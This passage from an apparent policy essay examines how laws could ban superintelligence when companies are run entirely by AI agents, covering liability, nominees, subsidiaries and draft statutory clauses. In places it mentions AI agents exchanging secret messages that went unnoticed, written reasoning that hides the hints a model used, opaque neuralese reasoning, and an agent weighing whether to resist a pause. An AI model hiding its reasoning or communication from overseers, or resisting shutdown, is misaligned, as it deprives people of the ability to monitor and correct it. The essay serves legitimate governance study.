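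A sole owner who keeps the whole $10 million is harder to deter. If the company has $5 million, he faces an expected fine of $1.5 million. With a 10% chance of going to prison, he would have to consider prison as bad as losing $85 million to be deterred. Prison therefore deters employees better than founders, and a fully automated company may have a founder but no employees.

Employees can also refuse to work. *machine organizations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this gives OpenAI's employees most of the power at the company, and that in an automated company the model would have that power. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. They used their power to restore a manager, not to stop dangerous research, but they could have stopped the company's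 work faster than any regulator could.

*Human Indignity* (2018), citing LoPucki, notes that a founder can limit his liability by giving up control when he launches the company. A law that punished only the people in control would reward founders for doing so.

Hoel and Aguirre would therefore make every company formed or doing business in a country name a human who really controls it and answers for its conduct. American law has a precedent in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning to others, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to use it. His fine was only $250, but the same principle would apply well to a company president who delegated everything to AI agents.

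### Intent in a billion documents

Many crimes require intent, and courts normally look for a corporation's intent in the minds of its employees. In an M-corp, the evidence would be in the agents' reasoning logs. According to Markovic, these could run to millions or billions of documents. An investigator who spent one minute on each decision would need about 120 years to review one year of the hypothetical research firm's decisions.

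Prosecutors would use software to search the logs, so the volume would probably be less of a problem than showing which agent's reasoning counted as the company's. One agent might consider an illegal plan and reject it, while another carried out part of the plan without knowing its purpose. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew. If a court did this with 200,000 agents, the company would count as knowing almost everything, but the court would still have to decide what the company intended. Delaware's draft presumes intent instead, which probably wouldn't work in a criminal trial.

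Some developers are also training models to reason in neuralese, formats that people find harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents pay more of the damages when those agents cause harm.

Readable logs are useful, but they can be misleading. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints about the answers to test questions. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A log that describes a crime is therefore good evidence against a company, but finding no such description is only weak evidence of innocence.

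Making developers liable would be a more reliable deterrent. If victims of a company with $5 million could also claim from a developer worth billions, the company's inability to pay would matter much less to them. The developer would have a reason to check its customers and limit what its agents can do. California already bars developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Developer liability is much less useful if the company downloaded its model from a developer abroad that no local court can reach.

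### What survives dissolution

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the off-switch problem is "already solved" for AI-run corporations because governments create corporations and can dissolve them.

Dissolution ends a company's existence in law, but it has no direct effect on a file of weights or on a copy that another company is running. It could even help the weights spread, because whoever winds up a company normally has to sell its assets to pay its creditors, and the weights may be its most valuable asset. The British draft's forfeiture order, which covers weights and hardware, is therefore a better tool than dissolution.

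Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' photos. The order was enforceable because humans at the company could certify that they had obeyed and could be punished for lying. The same order to an M-corp would apply only to the copies it admitted to having. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable hard drive. If the company has published the weights, no order can recall them.

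The law professor Wulf Kaal suggests a penalty that depends on reputation rather than money or deletion, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). Under certain conditions, an agent that has earned a good reputation would do better to accept a temporary pause than to resist and risk losing it. But Kaal finds that the prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. A superintelligence ban has no fixed end date, so an agent that the ban would shut down might have little reason to protect its reputation.

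A penalty imposed after the harm also works only if there is still a working court and somebody to compensate. That assumption is reasonable for price-fixing but makes little sense for a system that could disempower humanity, because a fine would come too late even if A were unlimited. The penalty also won't deter a founder who is sure that his system is safe, since he expects it to do no harm.

Speed makes the problem worse. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' secret messages, according to Sanders's office. In two weeks, the laboratory of 100,000 copies would do 33.6 million hours of work, which would take one person 16,800 years at 2,000 hours a year. To prevent irreversible harm, a regulator has to be able to stop the work on suspicion, before proving guilt.

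### Courts, banks and chips

A court that acts early can freeze assets before the group moves them. English judges can do this while a claim is still in progress. But the US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999) that federal judges generally can't freeze a defendant's assets merely to secure a future award of damages. Congress would have to give the regulator this power in the ban itself.

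In most American states, creditors can ask a court to undo transfers that a company made to keep assets from them, usually within four years. Moving assets to sister companies, as in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, therefore wouldn't necessarily protect them. But a creditor would have to trace every transfer and perhaps sue in several countries, against opponents that could file replies at any hour at almost no cost.

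Courts usually enforce difficult orders by threatening a person. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for contempt because he wouldn't hand over $2.5 million in his divorce. He said he no longer had the money, and jail didn't produce it. Jail does often get people to reveal passwords and account numbers, but an M-corp has nobody a judge could jail.

Banks can refuse to deal with a company long before any trial. Hoel and Aguirre suggest cutting M-corps off from banks by updating the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering. The existing standards require a bank to look for the humans who ultimately own or control a company. If the bank can't find any, it can record the senior manager instead, and a paid nominee could fill that role. An update would have to close this gap.

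*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. A company or machine would remain dormant unless its chain of control ended in a human or an accountable fiduciary, whether that chain consisted of shell companies or software. A machine that set its own goals could act only if somebody could stop it or recover from its mistakes. The one exception, which wouldn't cover an AI research agent, is a machine with permanently fixed behaviour, because its operator can set aside enough money in advance for the harm it could do.

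Even a perfect bank rule would miss companies that hold cryptocurrency, as Bayern's vending machines did at first. But a company that deals only in cryptocurrency still needs chips to run its agents, so the best way to stop its work quickly is through computing providers. If an M-corp rents its chips, the provider can turn off its agents in minutes without knowing which sister company is legally responsible.

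The research firm pays about $2 million a day for its agents, so its provider would easily notice it. If a hundred sister companies each paid $20,000 a day, they would look like ordinary customers, and if they used several providers, only a regulator could add up the bills. Providers also lose money when they turn customers away. A law could counter this by making them liable for work that continued after an official warning. If the company owned its chips, officials would have to seize them, which is slower, but chips are heavy and nobody can copy them.

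Hoel and Aguirre's national registry of AI agents would help providers and banks decide whom to serve. Each agent would have an ID, like a car's licence plate, that linked it to a human supervisor. This would work well for an agent that sells tea. But at the research firm, each of the 12 employees would be the listed supervisor of almost 17,000 agents. The registry would identify someone to blame, but it wouldn't show that anyone was actually supervising the agents.

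When a company won't obey, a court's last resort is its owners. The court can order a human shareholder to replace the AI manager or close the business, and can jail him if he refuses. Arbel and colleagues rely on this link to human owners in their A-corp proposal, but the link disappears if two companies own each other.

### Subsidiaries and contractors

In the 1960s a man named Carlton ran a New York taxi business through ten corporations, each with two cabs. Each cab carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. When one of the cabs seriously injured John Walkovszky, he sued Carlton and all ten corporations. New York's highest court held in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that dividing the business this way was not enough to make Carlton personally liable, but it accepted that a victim might be able to claim from all ten corporations if they were really one business.

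An AI company with $100 million could create twenty subsidiaries with $5 million each and let one of them do the prohibited research. The expected penalty would fall from $15 million to $1.5 million, even though the group would still have $100 million. If the law treated the twenty subsidiaries as one company, the expected penalty would return to $15 million.

Tax law has treated companies under common control as one for decades. American corporations used to pay a lower rate on their first $25,000 of profit, so owners divided one business into many to use the lower rate repeatedly. In 1969 Congress decided to phase this out by making companies under common control share one allowance. Sister companies now generally count as one group if the same five or fewer people own more than half of each, counting each person's stake only to the extent that it is identical in every company. The test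 is easy to apply because it only requires arithmetic, but an owner can arrange shareholdings to avoid it.

Banking law is more flexible. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it has 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company with a smaller stake controls the bank if it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. Holding only 24% therefore doesn't guarantee that a company avoids the law, although proving influence takes evidence and time.

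European competition law comes closest to what a ban would need, because it applies to an "undertaking", a business treated as one economic unit however many legal persons it contains. If a parent company owns all of a subsidiary, the courts presume that the parent decides how the subsidiary behaves. Unless the parent can disprove this, it is liable for the subsidiary's offences. The maximum fine is 10% of the whole undertaking's turnover.

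In *Skanska* (2019), the European Court of Justice also held companies liable for damage caused by dissolved companies whose businesses they had continued. Several Finnish companies had fixed the price of asphalt, and their owners later dissolved them and carried on the businesses through other companies. The city of Vantaa sued those successors for damages. The same rule would let a court hold a sister company liable if it restarted a dissolved M-corp's software and took over its customers.

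These rules would need some changes for automated companies. An ownership test can't catch two LLCs that own only each other, or companies owned by a thousand strangers with no real power. Regulators could catch them by testing who makes the decisions, looking at whether the companies follow the same AI manager, share accounts and memory, or give each other assets for free. Using the same model wouldn't be enough to show that companies are linked, because two rival tea shops might both rent Claude.

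Contractors are harder to catch with affiliate rules, since a contractor may be an independent business with other clients. Under America's Superfund law of 1980, a company that arranges for someone else to dispose of its hazardous waste can be liable for the clean-up, even if a contractor did the dumping. A ban could similarly apply to anyone who commissions prohibited research. Prosecutors would need to show that the customer knew what it was buying, which would be difficult if the customer had divided the work into hundreds of innocent-looking orders.

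### Renting an accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Someone for whom a 10% chance of prison is as bad as losing $200,000 might take the job for $250,000, which a company that gained $10 million from the offence could easily afford. Someone who was desperate or didn't understand the risk would do it for less. The prison sentence would then be a small business expense, and as *machine organizations* points out, jailing someone who is an officer only on paper doesn't affect how the organization works.

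The law already covers people who make a company's decisions through nominees. Under Australia's Corporations Act, which Blycha and colleagues quote, an officer can be anyone who takes part in a corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. British law also recognizes "shadow directors", whose instructions the official directors usually follow. But both rules are meant to identify a person. In an M-corp, investigators would find software behind the nominee, and behind the software perhaps only a founder who left years ago.

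*Park* has a related weakness because the Supreme Court said that an executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. A nominee who never had the passwords could truthfully argue this. To remove this defence, a legislature could make it an offence to accept the role without the power to stop the company. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that the nominee lacked that power, and a failed shutdown test would be good evidence.

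Legislators could also limit how many companies one person can answer for. India generally doesn't let anyone be a director of more than 20 companies at once. A similar limit would rule out the nominees LoPucki mentioned, who had more than 4,000 companies each. A group of thousands of M-corps would then need hundreds of willing people, any of whom could go to the police or demand more money to keep quiet. The limit wouldn't prevent a single dangerous laboratory from hiring one nominee, so the regulator would still have to interview that person.

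### Charters from abroad

Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another. At least four American states ban AI personhood, but those bans don't help with this.

American states have some power over companies formed elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) that a corporation is not a citizen with a constitutional right to do business in other states, although later decisions protect interstate trade from most discrimination. States normally require an outside company to register before doing business there and to name someone who will accept legal papers. An unregistered company usually can't sue in the state's courts. A state could refuse to register any company that has no accountable human, which would make it harder for an M-corp to collect debts owed to it and for thousands of M-corps to flood the courts with claims.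 Unregistered M-corps could still defend themselves if sued.

EU countries have less freedom to refuse each other's companies. In the 1990s a Danish couple formed a company called Centros in England, where it never traded, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register a branch. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Denmark had to register it, though it could still take measures against fraud. If one EU country allowed M-corps, the others might have to admit them unless they could persuade the court that a restriction was necessary to protect the public. A company from the Marshall Islands could not rely on this ruling.

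Few governments seem ready to allow a company with no humans. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even Argentina's bill requires human involvement. But a founder needs only one willing government, and small countries have often earned money by registering foreign-owned ships and companies.

How much a foreign charter protects a company depends on what the company does. A company that sells to Americans needs American customers and payment services, so the United States can set conditions for it. A laboratory that only does research for itself may need neither. American officials can still seize its chips if they are in Virginia, even if its charter is from the Marshall Islands. If the chips are in a country that refuses to help, company law will not reach them, and the other governments would need a treaty like the one Scher and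 colleagues propose, with inspectors who know where the chips are.

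## Wording a superintelligence prohibition for companies

A government can seize a company's chips or close its bank accounts only if the company has broken a rule, so it needs a written rule that makes the dangerous thing illegal. People who want such a rule for automated companies may have either of two aims.

Some object to companies with no humans in charge. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee argues that nothing should run a business firm unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it accountable for breaking them. This principle applies whatever the firm does and however capable the AI is. It would also permit AI managers if someone found a way to hold them accountable.

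Others object to superintelligence, whoever is in charge of it. A laboratory could have a human in every job and still build a system that nobody can control. They would consider a law that closes the tea shop a mistake, while Hoel and Aguirre, who want an accountable human in every company, would consider it a success.

Banning companies without humans and banning superintelligence are easy to confuse because a fully automated AI laboratory would violate both bans. A legislature could pass a popular law against companies without humans and wrongly believe it had banned superintelligence.

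### Six cases

Suppose a drafter wants to ban superintelligence and tries out each possible clause on six invented cases:

- The human laboratory has 3,000 employees, who have trained one superintelligent model and are now testing it. People choose the research and make every important decision.
- The automated laboratory has 100,000 AI agents and no people. Each agent is about as good as a competent researcher, and together they are developing better agents.
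- The AI-run shop sells tea online.
- The automated trading firm buys and sells shares. Every night its agents retrain the model that predicts prices.
- The government laboratory belongs to a defence ministry. Agents direct its research on more capable AI, and officials sign the paperwork.
- The volunteers are 400 people in a dozen countries who have never formed a company. They donate computing power to agents that are improving an openly published model, and they mostly let the agents decide what to try.

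No human controls the automated laboratory, the shop or the trading firm, because each belongs to a pair of companies that own each other.

A good superintelligence ban would stop the human, automated and government laboratories, as well as the volunteers, who are letting agents work towards superintelligence with little supervision. It would leave the shop and the trading firm to other laws.

### Four clauses for companies

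These clauses are illustrations, much shorter than a real statute would be:

1. Accountability clause: "No company may operate unless a named human has the power to stop all its work and is legally responsible for what it does."
2. Conduct clause: "No company may let AI agents direct the development of more capable AI."
3. Licence clause: "A company may develop more capable AI only with a licence, which it keeps only while humans direct the research."
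4. Purpose clause: "Developing superintelligence is outside the powers of every company, whatever its founding documents provide."

The accountability clause would close the automated laboratory, the shop and the trading firm on the day it took effect, but each could reopen as soon as it found a suitable person. The automated laboratory could then continue the same research. The clause would still do some good, because the laboratory would have one person with a strong reason to stop it. A company formed under Argentina's bill would comply if its human representative or its promoter could actually stop its agents. The human laboratory already has a chief executive, so it would not need to change anything.

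Closing the tea shop also has a drawback. In *Comunicado Oficial N°149*, Milei responds to Harari's comparison of AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company by replying that the state had given that company an army and the right to make treaties. He argues that an autonomous company that courts can dissolve or hold liable is not escaping the law but "being subjected to it". This argument is reasonable for a tea shop, whose assets might well cover any harm it does, but weak for the automated laboratory, because dissolving the company would not delete its agents.

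The conduct clause would apply to the automated laboratory even if it hired a human with a shutdown password, as long as agents still chose the research. It would not apply to the shop. The words "direct" and "more capable" are difficult to apply. A court would need something like the test of whether people understand the important decisions, or one employee who approved everything would count as directing the research. The trading firm's model also gets slightly more capable at predicting prices every night, so a prosecutor could charge the firm with a crime for routine maintenance unless the clause covered only general-purpose AI.

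A bigger problem is that the conduct clause would permit the superintelligent model in the human-run laboratory, because people directed its development. The laboratory would break the law only if it let the model direct work on a successor, and by then the superintelligence the drafter wanted to prevent would already exist.

The licence clause has nearly the same scope as the conduct clause but moves the burden of proof to the company. Under the conduct clause, a prosecutor has to prove that agents directed the research, and a company can cite thousands of logged human approvals in its defence. A licence applicant has to prove, before the research starts, that humans will direct it. The licence clause therefore works better against the automated laboratory. But the human laboratory would qualify for a licence, and could then present it as official approval of a superintelligence. The trading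 firm would need permission to retrain its model, unless the regulator exempted small or specialized projects.

Only the purpose clause would cover the human laboratory. That clause revives the doctrine of *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), under which a company could do only what its founding documents allowed. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), a company formed to make railway carriages had agreed to finance a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords held that the contract was void and that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid.

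The ultra vires doctrine harmed people who had dealt with a company in good faith, and legislatures have since removed most of its effect. In Delaware, a contract is no longer invalid just because the corporation lacked the power to make it. Shareholders can still ask a court to stop an unauthorized act, and the state's Attorney General can ask it to dissolve the corporation. Shareholders who invested in a laboratory because they wanted superintelligence won't sue, so enforcement would depend on the Attorney General.

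A legislature could restore the old rule for AI, so that a cloud provider couldn't enforce its contract with a prohibited laboratory. Providers would then check their customers carefully. But cancelling a contract doesn't undo a discovery, and the purpose clause on its own carries no prison sentence.

Purposes are also easy to describe in flattering terms. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, observes that the leading AI laboratories have tended to become public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a public benefit. Anthropic has been one since 2021 and OpenAI since October 2025. According to Gadinis, this form distributes authority over safety decisions but leaves the decisions open. Directors who sincerely believe that superintelligence will benefit everyone can pursue it under such a charter. The purpose clause would prohibit this, but the automated laboratory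 could answer that it is only developing slightly better research software. A court would then have to define superintelligence, which would not be necessary under the other three clauses.

### Governments and volunteers

All four clauses apply only to companies, so they do not cover the government laboratory or the volunteers. Replacing "company" with "person" would not be enough, because a ban has to name governments if it is meant to cover them. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that England's ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not apply to state prisons, because a statute does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. American courts similarly presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government.

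The word "person" covers individuals and, in American federal statutes, normally associations as well. Courts have also found ways to deal with unregistered groups. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal judge in California allowed people who lost money in a hack to argue that the members of a decentralized organization were partners, each liable for its debts. But a partnership is a business run for profit, and the volunteers give their work away, so prosecutors would have to charge them individually. Many could truthfully say that they had lent a graphics card and didn't know what the agents were doing with it.

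### A clause for models and a combined rule

A clause aimed at models could simply say, "Nobody may train or run a superintelligent AI model." It would stop the human laboratory without anyone having to check who works there, and it would not affect the shop or the trading firm. But it would not cover the automated laboratory, because none of its 100,000 agents is superintelligent. It also would not cover the volunteers or the government laboratory until one of their models became superintelligent, when it might be too late.

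A combined rule could read as follows:

> Nobody, including a government or an informal group, may
>
> (a) develop or run a superintelligent AI system, counting AI agents that work together as one system;
>
> (b) let AI agents direct the development of more capable general-purpose AI; or
>
> (c) develop such AI above a set scale without a licence and a named human who can stop the work.
>
> A licence is no defence to a charge under (a) or (b). Organizations under common control count as one.

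Part (a) covers the human laboratory. It also settles whether cooperating copies count as one system, which the British draft leaves to the courts. Part (b) covers the automated laboratory even if nobody can tell whether its agents are collectively superintelligent. The sentence about licences stops the human laboratory from using a licence to justify its model.

| Clause | Catches | Misses | Catches wrongly |
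|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Automated laboratory, until it names a suitable human | Human laboratory, government laboratory, volunteers | Shop, trading firm |
| Conduct | Automated laboratory | Human laboratory, government laboratory, volunteers | Trading firm, unless limited to general-purpose AI |
| Licence | Automated laboratory | Human laboratory, which qualifies for a licence; government laboratory, volunteers | Trading firm, unless the regulator exempts it |
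| Purpose | Human laboratory; automated laboratory, if a court accepts that it is pursuing superintelligence | Government laboratory, volunteers | None of the six |
| Model | Human laboratory | Automated laboratory; government laboratory and volunteers until they succeed | None of the six |
| Combined | Both private laboratories, government laboratory, volunteers | None of the six on paper | None of the six |

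The combined rule does best partly because its author knew the six cases in advance, whereas real companies would look for arrangements it doesn't cover. It would also cost more to enforce, because officials would have to test systems, audit people and trace ownership, and it would give defence lawyers more definitions to challenge. The volunteers would still be hard to find, and a government would still have to prosecute its own ministry.

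The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft bill from July on the ability to shut AI down, offers some precedent for covering both companies and technology in one law. It defines the terms "covered entity" and "covered technology", and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Annual updates would suit the scale in part (c), because the price of running agents keeps changing. They would suit parts (a) and (b) less well if those carried long prison sentences, since people need to know in advance what counts as a serious crime.

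### Restaurants and sandwiches

Dean Ball, an opponent of the ban, makes the best argument for regulating the company. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Liron Shapira hosted in late 2025, Ball defended the approach of his paper with Ramakrishnan. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that America regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. Ball answered that America does well when it regulates the restaurant that serves the sandwich. A restaurant may use computers to order the ham, but nobody regulates the computers for that reason. He thinks the AI model is a similarly bad target for regulation because it is a general-purpose technology.

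The comparison fits an automated laboratory even better. Its agents may exist for a few minutes and its models for a few months, but the organization keeps its chips, customers and research plan, so an inspector can still find the company a year later. Arbel and colleagues want AI-run companies to have a legal identity for much the same reason.

A rule for companies can also require people to take part in the research. Ball said in the debate that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that no such loop has ever run out of control. Tegmark replied that humans were part of all those loops and slowed them down. He compared AI that improves itself without people to a nuclear explosion, in which one splitting atom leads to two, then four, then eight.

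Suppose the first generation of an AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take about 24 months, and the eleventh takes less than nine hours. If people spend a month reviewing each generation before work on the next begins, ten generations take about 34 months, and the eleventh still takes about a month. In practice, development time would not keep halving, because experiments need time on the chips, but the review sets a minimum that doesn't depend on how fast the agents are. The conduct clause can create that delay if "direct" includes reviewing the results, but a test of a finished model can't.

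A company that breaks the conduct clause can also fix the violation by handing decisions back to people. The remedy for an illegal model is harsher. Under the Sanders bill, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". A laboratory's managers are more likely to report a problem they can fix by hiring reviewers than one that will make them lose their most valuable asset.

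### What human direction can't prevent

The first objection to making the company the regulated unit is that the accountability, conduct and licence clauses all permit laboratories staffed by people. An established laboratory of that kind is still the most likely place for someone to build a superintelligence, so those clauses do not ban superintelligence on their own.

Human direction also gives people less control as the AI improves. A researcher can judge the plans of an agent slightly worse than she is. If the agent is far better at every part of the job, she can't tell a good plan from a bad one and may have to either accept its advice or stop the work. The conduct clause is therefore most useful before AI reaches superintelligence, and a drafter who relies on it is counting on people to stop before that point.

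Ball has a different objection, about who would be left to do the research. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* describes his response to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Ball doesn't see how scientists could reach the consensus that the Statement requires without building at least large parts of a superintelligence and testing it under constraints. That work would need an exemption for a "sanctioned venue and institution". He expects a consortium of governments to run that institution, and governments already have armies and police. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

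In the debate he added that the exempt group would have a monopoly and might become a "global governmental cartel". His nightmare is a state in which a few people control the decisive technology, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their lives. He thinks licensing would make this substantially more likely.

A ban that covers only companies is especially open to this criticism. Under any of the four clauses for companies, the defence ministry's laboratory could continue while its private competitors closed, and the legislature would have created Ball's state monopoly without deciding to. The words "including a government" are therefore among the most important in the combined rule, and probably the first that a defence ministry would ask the legislature to remove.

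Ball's argument is weaker where it moves from an exemption to a monopoly. thezvi rejects the idea that the only options are a global body with unchecked power and building superintelligence as soon as possible. Several AI laboratories could hold permission for limited tests, much as about 50 laboratories worldwide work at the highest level of biological safety without a single institution controlling them. The comparison fails if the first AI laboratory to succeed gains a permanent lead, which many people on both sides consider possible.

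Leaving companies alone wouldn't remove the danger of concentrated power either. Ball himself told 80,000 Hours that the most successful "conquerors" of the modern era are businesses, not countries. A company that owned the only superintelligence might be as hard to resist as a government that did.

Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments continue without safety standards. If Ball is right, a ban that raised the risk of lasting tyranny by one percentage point would add a hundred times as much risk as it could remove. If Tegmark is right, the same ban would be well worth having even if it had only a small chance of working.

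Ball also doubts that anyone can define superintelligence in a statute without banning things people want. He imagines a system that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. In 2025 he expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous. This is a strong objection to the purpose clause, the model clause and part (a) of the combined rule. It doesn't apply in the same way to the conduct clause, because a company could still own Ball's system and use it for mathematics, medicine and law, as long as it didn't let the system direct research on its own successor.

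### Lifting the ban for one company

The Statement's conditions for ending the ban are scientific consensus and public support, neither of which is about a particular company. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory could control a superintelligence without agreeing that a firm with 12 employees could. Voters can't be expected to form an opinion on every applicant. Lifting the ban in general and approving a given company would therefore have to be separate decisions, made by different people.

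The general decision to lift the ban belongs most naturally to the legislature, which can repeal or amend its own law and has the best claim to speak for the public. The Sanders bill leaves the decision there by default. The release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent and gives no condition for lifting it. Only the bill's pause on other advanced AI is temporary. A data centre bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) also relies on Congress. It would stop new construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

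A permanent ban avoids part of Ball's objection, because if proof of safety wouldn't change the law, nobody needs an exemption to produce it. According to thezvi, Ball said his concern was the phrase "until proven safe", and that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Statement, because he had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball. thezvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

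Tegmark would have independent experts with no money at stake decide about each company, and the company would have to persuade them. He cites nuclear power, where a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. Ball replied that regulators ask an aircraft maker for facts that someone can check, not for proof that its plane will never crash. These facts include the chemistry of a turbine, who the risk officer is and how information moves through the business. He doubts that anyone knows the equivalent facts for a general-purpose AI. For a company, however, experts can check some of them, such as who is able to stop the agents, how quickly, and whether people understood last month's research.

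The question a law asks experts matters as much as who the experts are. Ball said he wouldn't support a law that made the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry about the outcome, and he would expect a useful and harmless model to win approval nine to nothing. He would worry about a panel of unions and other interested parties that could reject the same model because it might put people out of work. A drafter could address this concern by limiting the experts to one question, such as whether people can reliably stop and correct the company's agents, and leaving employment to other laws.

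An automated laboratory can't show that it is safe at full size without running at full size. The regulator could let it grow in stages. If it started with 100 agents and doubled every three months, provided it passed a test each time, it would exceed 100,000 agents after ten doublings, or two and a half years. If several companies went through the stages and published their results, no single institution would control the evidence. But some problems may appear only in large groups of agents, so any stage could be the first dangerous one, and the regulator would need its own way to turn off the chips.

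People outside the company would also have to repeat the most important tests. Otherwise the agents could write the safety case for their own release.

A government laboratory is the hardest applicant to judge because the regulator also works for the government. Inspectors from other countries would be more credible, but few defence ministries would let them in.
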